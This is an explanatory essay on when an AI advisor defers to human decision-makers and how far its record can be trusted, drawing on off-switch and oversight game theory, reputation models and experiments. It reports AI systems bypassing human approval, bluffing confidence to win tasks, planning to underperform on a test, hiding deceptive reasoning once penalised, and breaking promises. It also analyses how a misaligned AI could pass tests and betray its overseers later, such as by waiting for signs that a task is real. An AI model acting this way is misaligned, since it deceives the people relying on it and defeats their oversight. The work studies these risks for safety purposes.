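So far the council has chosen who decides, but a sufficiently capable AI may also have that choice. It might be able to open the floodgates through the city's control system, or to give the council whatever figure will make it spend what the AI thinks best. In both cases, the AI would be making the decision instead of the council. An AI shows *deference* if it waits for the principal's decision when it could act by itself.

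*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an AI would voluntarily defer to a human. The AI in its model wants whatever the human wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the AI off.

Suppose the action is worth either +10 or −20 to the human. The AI gives probability *p* to its being good, and the human judges it correctly with probability *r*. The expected payoffs are:

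- acting: 10*p* − 20(1 − *p*)
- switching off: 0
- waiting: 10*pr* − 20(1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)

Waiting yields 10 when the action is good and the human recognises it, and −20 when the action is bad and the human misses it. If *p* is below 2/3, acting has a negative expected payoff, so the AI compares waiting with switching off and prefers to wait if *r* > 2(1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). If *p* is above 2/3, it compares waiting with acting and prefers to wait if *r* > *p*/(2 − *p*).

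| AI's probability that the action is good | Best payoff without the human | Payoff from waiting for a perfect judge | How often the human must be right for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 (switch off) | 6.0 | more than 57.1% |
| 0.90 | 7.0 (act) | 9.0 | more than 81.8% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | more than 98.0% |

An AI that is 60% or 90% sure its action is good should therefore wait for a person who is right 90% of the time. An AI that is 99% sure should go ahead without asking, because the person would block a good action far more often than they would catch a bad one. The AI has the same goals as the person throughout, and it stops deferring only because it has learned more.

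Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad. The decision gives the AI more information, which can't hurt an AI that wants what the human wants. But an AI that is certain what the human wants will wait only for a human who never makes a mistake. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

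Designers could try to keep an AI deferential by making it less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that when the AI gets only a noisy indication of what its user wants, extra uncertainty past a certain point makes it more willing to wait but less useful. The loss is steeper when the AI has more actions to choose from. Overconfidence also makes an AI less useful. If an AI is 99% sure of actions that turn out to be good only 90% of the time, it acts alone and gets 7 points on average, but it would have averaged 7.9 by waiting for a person who is right 90% of the time. The AI can't detect its overconfidence by checking the same estimate that is too high.

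### When each side knows something the other does not

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants an AI's help to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the program for the job is written in legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the program is worth 0.

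| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person can judge the program only by its version. On version 1.0 the program is worth −1 on average, so the person refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth +2, so the person agrees. The expected payoff is 1.

The AI and the human can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits for approval only when the code is modern. Legacy code gives +3 or −1, an average of 1. When the AI waits, the human knows the code is modern, so they refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average payoff is 1.75. So even when the two have identical goals and the human is perfectly rational, the AI bypasses the human half the time under the best plan.

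Garber and colleagues also prove that if the AI's information adds nothing to the human's, the AI can always wait without loss. They also prove that if the human's information adds nothing to the AI's, there is an optimal plan in which the AI never waits, so nobody needs to consult the human. As the knowledge gap widens, more decisions move towards the second case.

Giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant of the example, the operating system has three equally likely versions, and the AI knows whether the code is type A or type B.

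| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the AI always to ask first and for the person to agree only to version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If the person sees the whole number and the AI still always asks, the payoff rises to 7/6. It reaches 4/3 if the AI runs type A without asking and asks only about type B, because the person then knows that a request means type B and needs to refuse only version 1.0. A better-informed person can make more use of the hint in a request, so the AI asks only when the hint is useful.

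The AI could tell the person what it knows. In the first example, naming the type of code before every decision would raise the payoff to 2, and the AI could then always wait. Garber and colleagues show that this works in general if the AI can pass on everything it has observed. If it can pass on only part, more communication can make it wait less. They construct games in which allowing the AI one extra message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. A far more capable advisor will usually be able to pass on only part of what it has observed, because nobody on the council could take in all of it.

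### Do people at least know what they want?

One reply is that humans always know something the AI doesn't, namely their own preferences. In the original off-switch game, these preferences are the human's private information, and they give the AI its reason to wait for the human's decision. An AI may know exactly how high the river will rise without knowing whether the residents would prefer a higher wall or their view of the water.

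But an AI can also learn about preferences from what people say and do. In the earlier example of an action worth +10 or −20, suppose the AI starts with a 60% probability that the action is worth +10. Anyone who is right more than 57.1% of the time is then worth asking. Now suppose the AI studies the residents' past votes, letters and house purchases, and can then tell with 95% accuracy whether they would want the action. If the evidence is favourable, the probability rises to 96.6%, and asking is worthwhile only if the human is right more than 93.4% of the time. If the evidence is unfavourable, the probability falls to 7.3%, and the human must be right more than 96.2% of the time. Someone who is right 90% of the time is therefore worth asking before the AI does this research but not afterwards, whatever the AI finds.

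Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the human's decision is the AI's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, the AI might have a reason to disable its off switch, consult them and only then decide whether to act. So the reply works as long as the AI can't find out what people want another way.

It still holds to some extent even then. Votes and house purchases reflect people's mistakes and lack of money as well as their wishes, so an AI that infers their wishes from this evidence may be confident and wrong. The residents' refusal could be the only sign of the error. People may also change their minds while they deliberate, in which case the AI would be predicting a preference that does not exist yet. And they may care about making the decision themselves. Garber and colleagues point out that a payoff function may leave out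 part of what people want, so an AI that avoids being switched off in order to maximise the payoff may still be doing something people would object to.

### A game in which both sides learn when to ask

The off-switch game covers a single decision, but a city's AI might make thousands, and nobody can watch them all. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a series of decisions. At each step, the AI either acts alone ("play") or defers ("ask"). At the same time, the human either lets it proceed ("trust") or gets ready to intervene ("oversee"). The human can replace the AI's action or shut it down only if the AI asks while the human is overseeing. Otherwise, the AI does what it had planned.

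They prove that, under two conditions, if the AI gains by switching from "ask" to "play" at some point, the human does not lose by it. The first condition is that the game has a *potential*, a single number that changes by exactly as much as a player's own payoff whenever that player alone changes strategy. The second is that the rest of the human's payoff, which the potential leaves out, does not fall when the AI asks less often. The result follows because any gain to the AI raises the potential by the same amount, and since the rest of the human's payoff does not fall, the human gains at least as much as the AI.

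Both conditions are hard to meet. The second fails if people value being consulted for its own sake. The simplest way to meet both is to give the AI and the human identical payoffs, but then the guarantee means only that what is good for one is good for the other. In the flood game, their payoffs can differ. Suppose the AI has a bias of 30 million and the council overrules it by spending 50 million. If the AI stops asking and spends what it likes, its expected loss falls from 1,733 to zero, while the council's rises from 833 to 900. The AI gains at the council's expense, so the two conditions can't both hold.

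Overman and Bayati also derive a weaker guarantee for nearly identical payoffs. If each side's payoff at every step differs from a shared payoff by at most *κ*, the human loses at most 4*κ*/(1 − *γ*) when the AI gains by acting alone, where *γ* measures how much the players value the future. With *γ* at 0.99, a common choice in machine learning, the limit is 400 times *κ*, so a small difference in goals can add up to a large loss over a long relationship.

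They tested the idea on a simulated 15-by-15 grid. They first trained an AI to cross it efficiently, then declared a random quarter of the open squares forbidden without retraining it. A second layer of software learned when the AI should ask, and another program, standing in for the human, learned when to oversee. The overseer could recognise forbidden squares but could not identify the best route, so its only correction was a random safe move. Both programs received the same penalties: 50 points for entering a forbidden square, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing. After training, the AI no longer entered forbidden squares and still reached the goal, but by a longer path.

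This is encouraging for a council that could never design a flood wall but can say "do not flood the hospital". The approach depends on a list of forbidden outcomes that the overseer can recognise in time. Overman and Bayati admit that it is harder when the human is much less capable than the AI. A person who can't suggest a good alternative can often only stop the work, and this may teach the AI not to ask. The developers must also be able to impose the arrangement on a very powerful system.

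### Deference as a fixed rule

In all these games the AI waits only when its own calculation favours waiting. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) lists four ways researchers have tried to make AI accept correction: giving it the uncertainty used in the off-switch game, making it indifferent to human intervention, keeping it unaware of oversight, and making it switch itself off if it causes damage. Keeping it unaware seems hopeless for an advisor that predicts its principal well. Uncertainty can also have strange effects when there is more than one AI. When Dable-Heath and colleagues computed the equilibria for two AIs that were unsure whether their interests conflicted, they found cases where an AI became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less reliable.

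Developers could instead train the AI to wait for the principal's decision regardless of its own estimates. In the off-switch example, an AI that is correctly 99% sure an action is good gets 9.7 points by acting and 8.89 by waiting for a person who is right nine times in ten, so the rule loses 0.81 points per decision. But if a flaw in training has left the AI 99% sure of actions that are good only half the time, acting gives −5 points and waiting gives 3.5, so the rule gains 8.5 points. On these numbers, the rule is worth having if the chance of such a flaw is above 8.7%.

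The developers have to do this calculation because they can't rely on the AI to do it. An AI with the flaw would greatly underestimate its own chance of being flawed and conclude that the rule was unnecessary. The same conclusion would be correct coming from an AI without the flaw, and outsiders couldn't tell which AI they had. Once the developers have good evidence that the chance is well below 8.7%, the rule does more harm than good and they could relax it.

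The main argument against a fixed rule is that waiting can do serious harm. If the river is about to overflow at three in the morning and no councillor is awake, an AI that waits for approval will let the city flood. An exception for emergencies would solve this, but if the AI decides what counts as an emergency, it has the last word again. The council can avoid some of the difficulty by deciding in advance, for instance by authorising the AI to open certain gates once a gauge passes a set height. This works like the spending limit, since the council hands over a decision within bounds it has set.

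A rule that the AI must wait for the council's decision protects only the council's formal authority. The AI still follows the rule if the council approves every recommendation unread, or if the AI recommends spending 100 million because it predicts that the council will then spend 60 million. To protect the council's real authority, the rule would also have to cover how the AI presents its advice.

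Real authority can also pass to the AI one decision at a time. A city council might hand over the floodgates, then the budget forecasts, then the building permits, each for a good reason. If the council still has to approve what the AI does but nobody has time to consider it, the AI may end up governing the city although no one proposed that it should.

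## What a record of good advice proves

A council that hands over decisions to an AI one at a time usually does so because the AI's advice has been good so far. How much that record proves depends on what a misaligned AI, one with aims the council would reject, would have done in the same position.

### Why a misaligned advisor behaves well

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses a principal who must decide whether to trust an advisor with unknown motives. The advisor can show that it is reliable only through its actions, so it becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. An honest advisor can earn trust this way without a binding contract. But a dishonest one also benefits from a good reputation, so it has a reason to behave just as well until it can gain more by exploiting the principal's trust than by keeping it. Kreps and Wilson (1982) had already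 shown that when people are unsure what type of player they face, one type may imitate another to build a reputation.

Suppose 5% of advisors are misaligned, so the odds that the council's advisor is misaligned are 5 to 95. For every good recommendation, Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the probability that a misaligned advisor would have given it, divided by the probability that an honest one would. If misaligned advisors copy honest ones perfectly, which economists call pooling, this ratio is 1, and the council's estimate is still 5% after a thousand good recommendations.

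If misaligned advisors instead gave bad advice 1% of the time, and honest ones never did, the ratio would be 0.99. The same thousand recommendations would then reduce the estimate from 5% to about 1 in 440,000. The record is identical in both cases, so the council can't use it to tell which case it is in. The council does learn that the AI can give good advice, because an AI without that ability couldn't have produced the record.

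In other cases, only some misaligned advisors imitate honest ones. Suppose 15% of advisors are misaligned, and the council faces a small decision followed by a large one. It relies on an advisor only if the chance of betrayal is at most 10%. If every misaligned advisor behaved well on the small decision, 15% of those with a clean record would still be misaligned, so the council would not rely on them for the large one and the misaligned advisors would gain nothing by waiting. Some of them therefore betray the council on the small decision. Of every 100 advisors, 85 are honest, about 5.6 betray the council on the small decision and about 9.4 wait, so exactly 10% of those with a clean record are misaligned. If betrayal is worth 50 on the small decision and 100 on the large one, the council relies on advisors with a clean record for the large decision half the time, and misaligned advisors gain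 50 on average whether they betray it early or wait.

In this example, a clean record lowers the council's estimate of the chance that the AI is misaligned from 15% to 10%. If the council had started at 5%, it would have trusted the AI with the large decision anyway. Every misaligned advisor would then have waited for that decision, and a clean record would have left the estimate at 5%. A record is therefore more informative when the principal is suspicious enough that an advisor that waits might never be trusted with the large decision.

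### When betrayal starts to pay

Suppose each further period of trust is worth 1 to a misaligned AI, and its discount factor is 0.99, meaning that it values each period at 99% of the one before. All future trust is then worth

0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + ... = 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99.

If the council would notice a betrayal and never trust the AI again, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 gains from betrayal only when a single decision offers it more than 99. The limit is 9 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 999 with a discount factor of 0.999. A patient AI will therefore behave well at higher stakes than an impatient one.

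People tend to start with small decisions and raise the stakes as trust grows. Suppose betrayal is worth 10 on the first decision, and the council raises the stakes by 5% after every good recommendation until they reach 500. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 betrays the council when the stakes reach about 17, so starting small exposes it while little is at stake. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 still behaves well when the stakes pass 99, because waiting for the next decision raises the value of betrayal by 5% and the delay reduces it by only 1%. When the stakes stop rising, its record is at its best, with about 80 good recommendations, and it betrays the council for 500.

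The limit of 99 also assumes that the council will notice a betrayal. If it has only a 30% chance of noticing, the AI risks losing about 30 on average, so it gains from any betrayal worth more than that. The city's wall has only about a 14% chance of facing a 200-year flood within 30 years, so the limit for the decision about the wall falls to about 14, and the delay lowers it further.

An advisor that knows when the relationship will end also has less to gain from staying trusted. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research on eBay, where sellers' negative feedback rises by 44% before they leave. The paper's simulated marketplace used OpenAI's GPT-4o for both buyers and sellers. Only the sellers knew the quality of their goods, so buyers relied on advertisements and ratings. When ratings were the only restraint, sellers misrepresented quality.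 Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. A council could ask an AI company for a similar deposit, but to collect it, the council would have to prove that the advice was bad.

Concern for reputation can make even a well-meaning advisor lie. In *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001), the advisor and the decision maker want the same thing, but the decision maker suspects that the advisor favours one option. If the council suspects its AI of favouring expensive walls, an AI that shares the council's goals may recommend a wall that is too cheap so that the council will listen to it next time. Morris shows that if the advisor cares enough about its reputation, its advice conveys no information.

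### The treacherous turn

In the calculation above, the AI loses 99 by betraying the council because the council can stop trusting it. If the AI becomes so powerful that people can no longer stop it, it loses nothing and gains from even a small betrayal. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes a *treacherous turn*, in which a weak AI cooperates more as it gets smarter, but begins without warning to pursue its own goals once it is strong enough. In Bostrom's story, driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they become more intelligent, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A still smarter AI then passes every test in a closed environment, and its developers let it out. The safety data are accurate, but they come from machines that could not have planned a betrayal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025)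 compares the problem to that of King Lear, who asks his daughters how much they love him before he divides his kingdom. The two who flatter him turn on him once they have the land.

Bostrom warns against interpreting the idea too narrowly. An AI might accept its own shutdown if it expected the developers to build a successor with similar goals. It might malfunction in a way that gave them false confidence in the next system. It might also have no plan to deceive anyone. An AI that wants to please its sponsor may do good work for years, until it works out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would please the sponsor more.

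Even when an advisor has no long-term plan, its good record in one situation can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five language-model agents play ten rounds of various games. In each round the agents planned privately, announced what they would do, and then acted. In a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort any player makes, Claude Opus 4.6 kept its word all 1,000 times. In another, where everyone loses unless one player makes a sacrifice, it broke its word 61.9% of the time. GPT-5.2's rate of broken promises ranged from 15.3% to 96.7% across the six games. Some broken promises did no harm. Llama 4 Maverick often announced an expensive order at a shared dinner and then chose a cheap one, which left the whole group better off. Even so, Claude's record in the first game would have been a bad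 basis for predicting its behaviour in the second.

### Objections to the treacherous turn

Some critics think the argument proves too much. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, Danaher compares it to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that suffering that seems pointless is no evidence against God, because humans can't know what reasons God might have for allowing it. Bostrom similarly argues that behaviour that seems friendly doesn't show that an AI is safe, because people may be unable to understand its long-term plans.

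Danaher sees two possible conclusions. The first is that the argument is absurd. It resembles David Hume's point that past sunrises cannot prove the sun will rise tomorrow, and anyone who accepted it would have to wonder whether a self-driving car is already hiding its intelligence. In that case, people should continue the cautious testing that has served them well. The second is that Bostrom is right and should be even more worried than he is, in which case people should stop all AI research.

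The reputation models support a position between these conclusions. Unlike the sun, a misaligned AI could gain by behaving well for a thousand days and then stopping. But it will copy an honest AI only if it gains by waiting and can predict what people would punish. Evidence on either point, or about the AI's goals, could justify trust even if its record can't. The argument also gives no reason to raise the 5% estimate. If both kinds of AI behave alike, a thousand good recommendations leave the estimate unchanged, and people have to base it on something other than the AI's behaviour.

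Another objection is that a misaligned AI would give itself away early. The LessWrong page *Treacherous Turn* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who argued in 2016 that an AI with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, since a web of lies soon becomes complicated. On this view, an AI without those values would reveal its bad intentions before it learned to hide them, which some writers call a "sordid stumble". This is plausible for an AI that has to keep up a false story, but the advisor in our example doesn't need one while it waits. It gives honest advice, which only requires knowing what good advice is, and a useful advisor has to know that anyway.

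Experiments haven't settled the dispute. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on hidden behaviour in AI, describes an attempt to produce a treacherous turn in simple simulated environments. The researchers rewarded AI agents for turning once an observer could no longer stop them, but none learned to do so through ordinary training. The researchers could easily create the behaviour by tampering with the training data or giving agents examples to imitate. That simple agents didn't discover the strategy tells us little about an AI that can read about it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares the wider research on whether AI systems scheme against their developers to early attempts to teach apes language, which suffered from researcher bias and unclear standards of evidence. It concludes that the methods used to study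 AI scheming are too weak to support strong claims either way.

### Honesty and ability as separate unknowns

In the models so far, honest advisors always give good advice. Real ones sometimes fail, so a principal who sees a failure has to ask whether the AI lied or was not good enough. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models this problem. A user has a series of tasks, such as features to add to a program. For each one, an AI reports high or low confidence, and the user either delegates the task or does it herself. The AI knows its true chance of success, and it collects a fee for each delegated task even if it fails. An honest AI reports its confidence truthfully, while a strategic AI reports whatever will earn it the most fees.

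Suppose a task is worth 10 to the user. She can do it herself at a cost of 4 and be certain to succeed, or delegate it to the AI for a fee of 1. Doing it herself leaves her with 6. If the AI succeeds with probability *ρ*, delegating leaves her with 10*ρ* − 1 on average. She should delegate if this is more than 6, so her threshold is *ρ* = 0.7.

Now suppose the AI succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. The user wants to delegate only the easy ones, but a strategic AI reports high confidence on every task. Suppose also that half the tasks are easy and that the AI has a one-third chance of being honest. Out of 100 tasks, she should expect high-confidence reports on all 50 easy ones and 33 of the hard ones. She should therefore expect about 60% of the tasks with high-confidence reports to be easy and the AI to succeed on 70% of them, which is exactly her threshold. If the AI were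 less able, she would have to be more confident of its honesty to reach that threshold.

| Share of tasks the AI finds easy | Lowest probability of honesty at which a high report is worth acting on |
|---|---|
| 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 71% |
| 40% | 56% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 0% |

An AI that finds at least 60% of the tasks easy can get the work even from a user who is certain the AI is strategic. A more capable AI therefore has less need for a reputation for honesty.

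Arghal and colleagues call the combinations at or above these limits "conditional trust", because the user delegates if the AI reports high confidence. They call the combinations below the limits "distrust". There, she never delegates and so never sees a success that could change her mind. In the region they call "blind trust", the AI's reputation for ability is so strong that she may delegate even when it reports low confidence.

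In this game, fully honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user believed that even strategic AIs reported honestly, she would assume that every report of high confidence came from an easy task. The AI fails on one easy task in ten, so she would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic AI could therefore report high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and fail without damaging its reputation for honesty.

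A strategic AI bluffs more when its reputation is good enough to survive a failure. Arghal and colleagues model this with two rounds and a user who delegates only after a high report. If her trust would survive a failure, the AI bluffs on every hard task, however much it cares about the future. If one failure would end her trust, bluffing on a hard task gives the AI a 60% chance of losing the next fee. It then bluffs on every hard task only if it values the current fee at more than 60% of the next one. Otherwise it bluffs on some hard tasks, and does so more often if the user starts with more trust in its honesty or ability.

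The same report can also move the user's estimates of the AI's honesty and ability in opposite directions. If every strategic AI claims high confidence, a report of low confidence shows that the AI is honest but suggests that it is less able. The user then does the task herself, so she never finds out whether the AI would have failed. An AI can therefore report low confidence to avoid damaging evidence. In some equilibria it does this even on easy tasks, but only if the user thinks it is more likely to be strategic than honest.

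### What a language model reported

Arghal and colleagues had a language model play the strategic AI and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail and on 98% of the easy ones. In cases where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, it bluffed 72% of the time. It seems to have bluffed less than predicted because it underestimated both how likely the user was to delegate after a high report and how well its reputation would survive a failure. When she was certain to delegate after such a report, it put the chance at 68% on average. Better prediction of the user would therefore have made it bluff more.

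The researchers then gave the model real multiple-choice mathematics questions without telling it how likely it was to be right. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 percentage points outside the game and by 19.2 points inside it. Its confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were correct inside the game. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 86.8% outside the game.

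To measure the harm, Arghal and colleagues calculated how much ideal users would gain from an AI that behaved as the model did in the first experiment. Suppose a user would gain $100 by using an honest AI instead of doing everything herself. A user who believes the model's reports gains only $32, losing 68% of the benefit. A sophisticated user who knows exactly how the model reports, and responds as well as possible, gains about $52, so her knowledge recovers only 29% of the loss. She can't gain the other $48 because the model gives the same report for easy tasks and many hard ones, and she can't tell them apart.

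If every AI is strategic, more ability reduces the harm but doesn't eliminate it. A trusting user does worse than she would without any AI unless at least 64% of the AIs are of the more able type. Even if all of them are, she loses 36% of the possible gain. When more than 73% are of that type, she does better than a sophisticated user with mistaken beliefs about the AIs, because the sophisticated user turns down too many that are worth using.

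In these calculations the user can always do the task herself, but people who depend on a far more capable AI often can't, or can do so only at great expense. If doing the task herself cost 9 instead of 4, her threshold would fall from 0.7 to 0.2, and she would delegate even tasks on which the AI succeeds only 40% of the time. She would learn a great deal about the AI from seeing the outcome of every task, but she couldn't act on that knowledge until she had a better alternative.

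### Testing a copy of the advisor

Running copies of an AI can help a council estimate the AI's reporting rule, and may also reveal whether the AI would betray the council. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate another. In its main example, Alice has savings of $100,000 and can hire a company's AI to manage them. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes her savings and the profit, $150,000 in all. If Alice can't simulate the AI, she doesn't hire it, because the company would gain more by having it defect.

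Now suppose Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and find out what it will do. Testing every time can't be an equilibrium. The company would then always cooperate, so Alice could save the fee by trusting it blindly, and the company would start to cheat. In the equilibrium with testing, both sides sometimes take a chance:

- The AI defects 7% of the time. Blind trust then costs Alice an average of 7% of $100,000, which is exactly the price of the test.
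- Alice tests five times out of six. If the AI defects, the company has a one-in-six chance of getting $150,000, which is worth the same as the $25,000 it gets by cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000, whereas both get nothing if she refuses. When the test is cheaper, the AI defects less often, although Alice doesn't test more often. At $1,000, she still tests five times out of six, but the AI defects only 1% of the time. A test that costs more than $20,000 isn't worth using.

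The test loses much of its value if the AI can make random choices that Alice can't predict. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) describes a variant with different sums, in which the test tells Alice only how often the AI cooperates. If she trusts the AI, she gains $20,000 when it cooperates and loses $100,000 when it doesn't. Once she has paid for the test, she will trust any AI that cooperates more than five times in six, so the company has no reason to offer one that cooperates much more often. At that rate her average gain is close to zero and doesn't cover the cost of the test, so she refuses to deal with the company.

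Testing can help again if Alice can trust the AI partially, for example by using a safer bank where she gains only $10,000 but can lose at most $25,000. She then prefers full trust only if the AI cooperates at least 88% of the time, so the company has to offer that rate. The company still occasionally sends an AI that always steals, and a cheap test saves Alice more than it costs by catching that AI. Both sides profit as long as the AI can't tell how far Alice is trusting it. A council's spending limit is also a form of partial trust, but an AI that knows the limit can behave well while spending is under it and wait for the council to raise it.

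### An AI that recognises tests

These simulation games assume that the AI doesn't know when it is being tested, or can't react if it does. When that assumption fails, test results can mislead. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that detected emissions tests and switched to a cleaner mode until the test was over. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) gives an early example from a language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was told that a high score in biology would prevent its release, and it first planned to give some wrong answers. It then reasoned that this was probably a test of its ethics and submitted the correct answers.

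The paper gives the example of an AI that writes computer code. Its developers run 1,000 tests, release it if it passes them all, and then use it 10,000 times. A misaligned AI wants to plant security flaws in the code it writes after release. If it can always recognise a test, it passes every one, and the developers learn nothing about its intentions from the results.

If the AI can never recognise a test, it has to plant flaws at the same rate *p* in tests and in real use. It passes all the tests with probability (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ and then plants 10,000*p* flaws on average. The expected number of planted flaws is the product of the two, which is highest when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The AI then has a 37% chance of passing, and plants about ten flaws if it does. If the developers started with a 5% estimate that it was misaligned, a clean result would lower that estimate to 1.9%.

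More tests would hardly lower the AI's chance of passing. With 10,000 tests, that chance would still be 37%, but the AI would plant only about one flaw in 10,000 uses instead of ten. Tests that the AI can't recognise therefore do more to restrain a misaligned AI than to expose it. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, also find that such tests can either screen out a misaligned AI or discipline it after release, even if the principal can't punish it or limit what it does.

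Most AIs will fall somewhere between these extremes and recognise only some situations as real or as tests. If real tasks often contain something that no test could, the AI can behave well until it sees such a sign. It then passes every test, however many the developers run. If instead tests often contain signs that they are tests, the AI can treat any task without such a sign as probably real. It misbehaves on those tasks, and the developers can catch it when one of them turns out to be a test. So a few unmistakably real tasks help a misaligned AI more than many easily recognised tests do.

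The developers must also be able to recognise a bad answer, because an AI that plants only flaws they can't detect will pass however many tests they run. Punishing the flaws they do detect may teach it to hide the rest. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues report that when OpenAI penalised its o3 model for showing deceptive reasoning, the model eventually learned to conceal the signs while keeping the behaviour.

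Nobody knows whether greater capability will favour the testers or the AI. Advanced AI could help people build more realistic tests, but it would also be better at noticing their flaws. A council could make real questions look more like tests by sending its AI only river levels and rainfall in a standard form, without dates, names or news. This would remove many clues, but also information the AI needs to give good advice. Real questions would be hardest to disguise as tests in a major flood, when the AI needs live data from the whole region and the council could hardly have faked all of it.

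## Whether people can tell good advice from bad

Bad advice damages an AI's reputation only if somebody notices it was bad. The models of reputation and testing assume that the principal sees the outcome or recognises a flaw, and then draws the right conclusion. In experiments, people do this fairly well under some conditions and hardly at all under others.

### Advisors that were always right or always wrong

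Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments on how people respond to an advisor's record. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool goes up or down when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. (It goes down, which only 19% of people got right in an earlier trial.)

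Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. Depending on the participant, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, which gave it a good, mixed or bad record. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants got feedback by seeing the correct answer after each conversation.

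The table shows how many participants adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question.

| Participant's first answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Advisor always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
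| Confident and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

With feedback, people relied more on an advisor that had been right. Without feedback, there was no detectable difference in persuasiveness between an advisor that had been wrong four times in a row and one that had been right four times, and the gap between 38% and 48% may be due to chance.

Even feedback had a limited effect on people who were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61% of them followed an advisor that had just been wrong four times, compared with about 40% who would have switched by chance. They did so even though they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

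In the third experiment, feedback exposed the advisor that lied from the start, but it also made people more vulnerable to the one that waited. The advisor always argued for the wrong answer to the fifth question, so everyone who followed it made a mistake. The advisor with a perfect record until then therefore behaved like the patient misaligned AI in the reputation models. It misled 38% of the participants who got no feedback and 67% of those who did.

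Participants were also poor at telling why an advisor had been wrong. In the first experiment, those with the worst advisor rated honest mistakes (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as someone having told the advisor to mislead them (5.9). A council that can't tell sabotage from honest mistakes might respond to sabotage by asking the AI to be more careful.

### People trusted the AI more than other people

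The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors, who were other participants, and gave feedback to everyone receiving advice. People ended up with the AI's answer in 83% of conversations and with the human advisor's in 65%. The AI already had an advantage in the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a record. When the first advisor disagreed with them, people adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50% of the time. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts high and falls only when people see mistakes.

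A perfect record also helped the AI advisor more than it helped human advisors. On the fifth question, 90% of people followed an AI that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that may be due to chance. Bad explanations may have made people less willing to follow human advisors with good records. One advisor correctly predicted how a balloon would move but said that helium makes it defy gravity.

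These experiments were short and participants earned nothing extra for correct answers, so people might be more careful with a real decision. The experiments also covered only questions with definite answers. People can reasonably expect an AI to know more than they do about such questions, and some of the participants' trust would have benefited them with an AI that was trying to help.

### Judging the advisor by one's own answers

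Someone who gets no feedback can still compare the advisor's answers with her own. Suppose each question has two possible answers, she is right with probability *q*, the advisor is right with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent. They then agree with probability

*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*).

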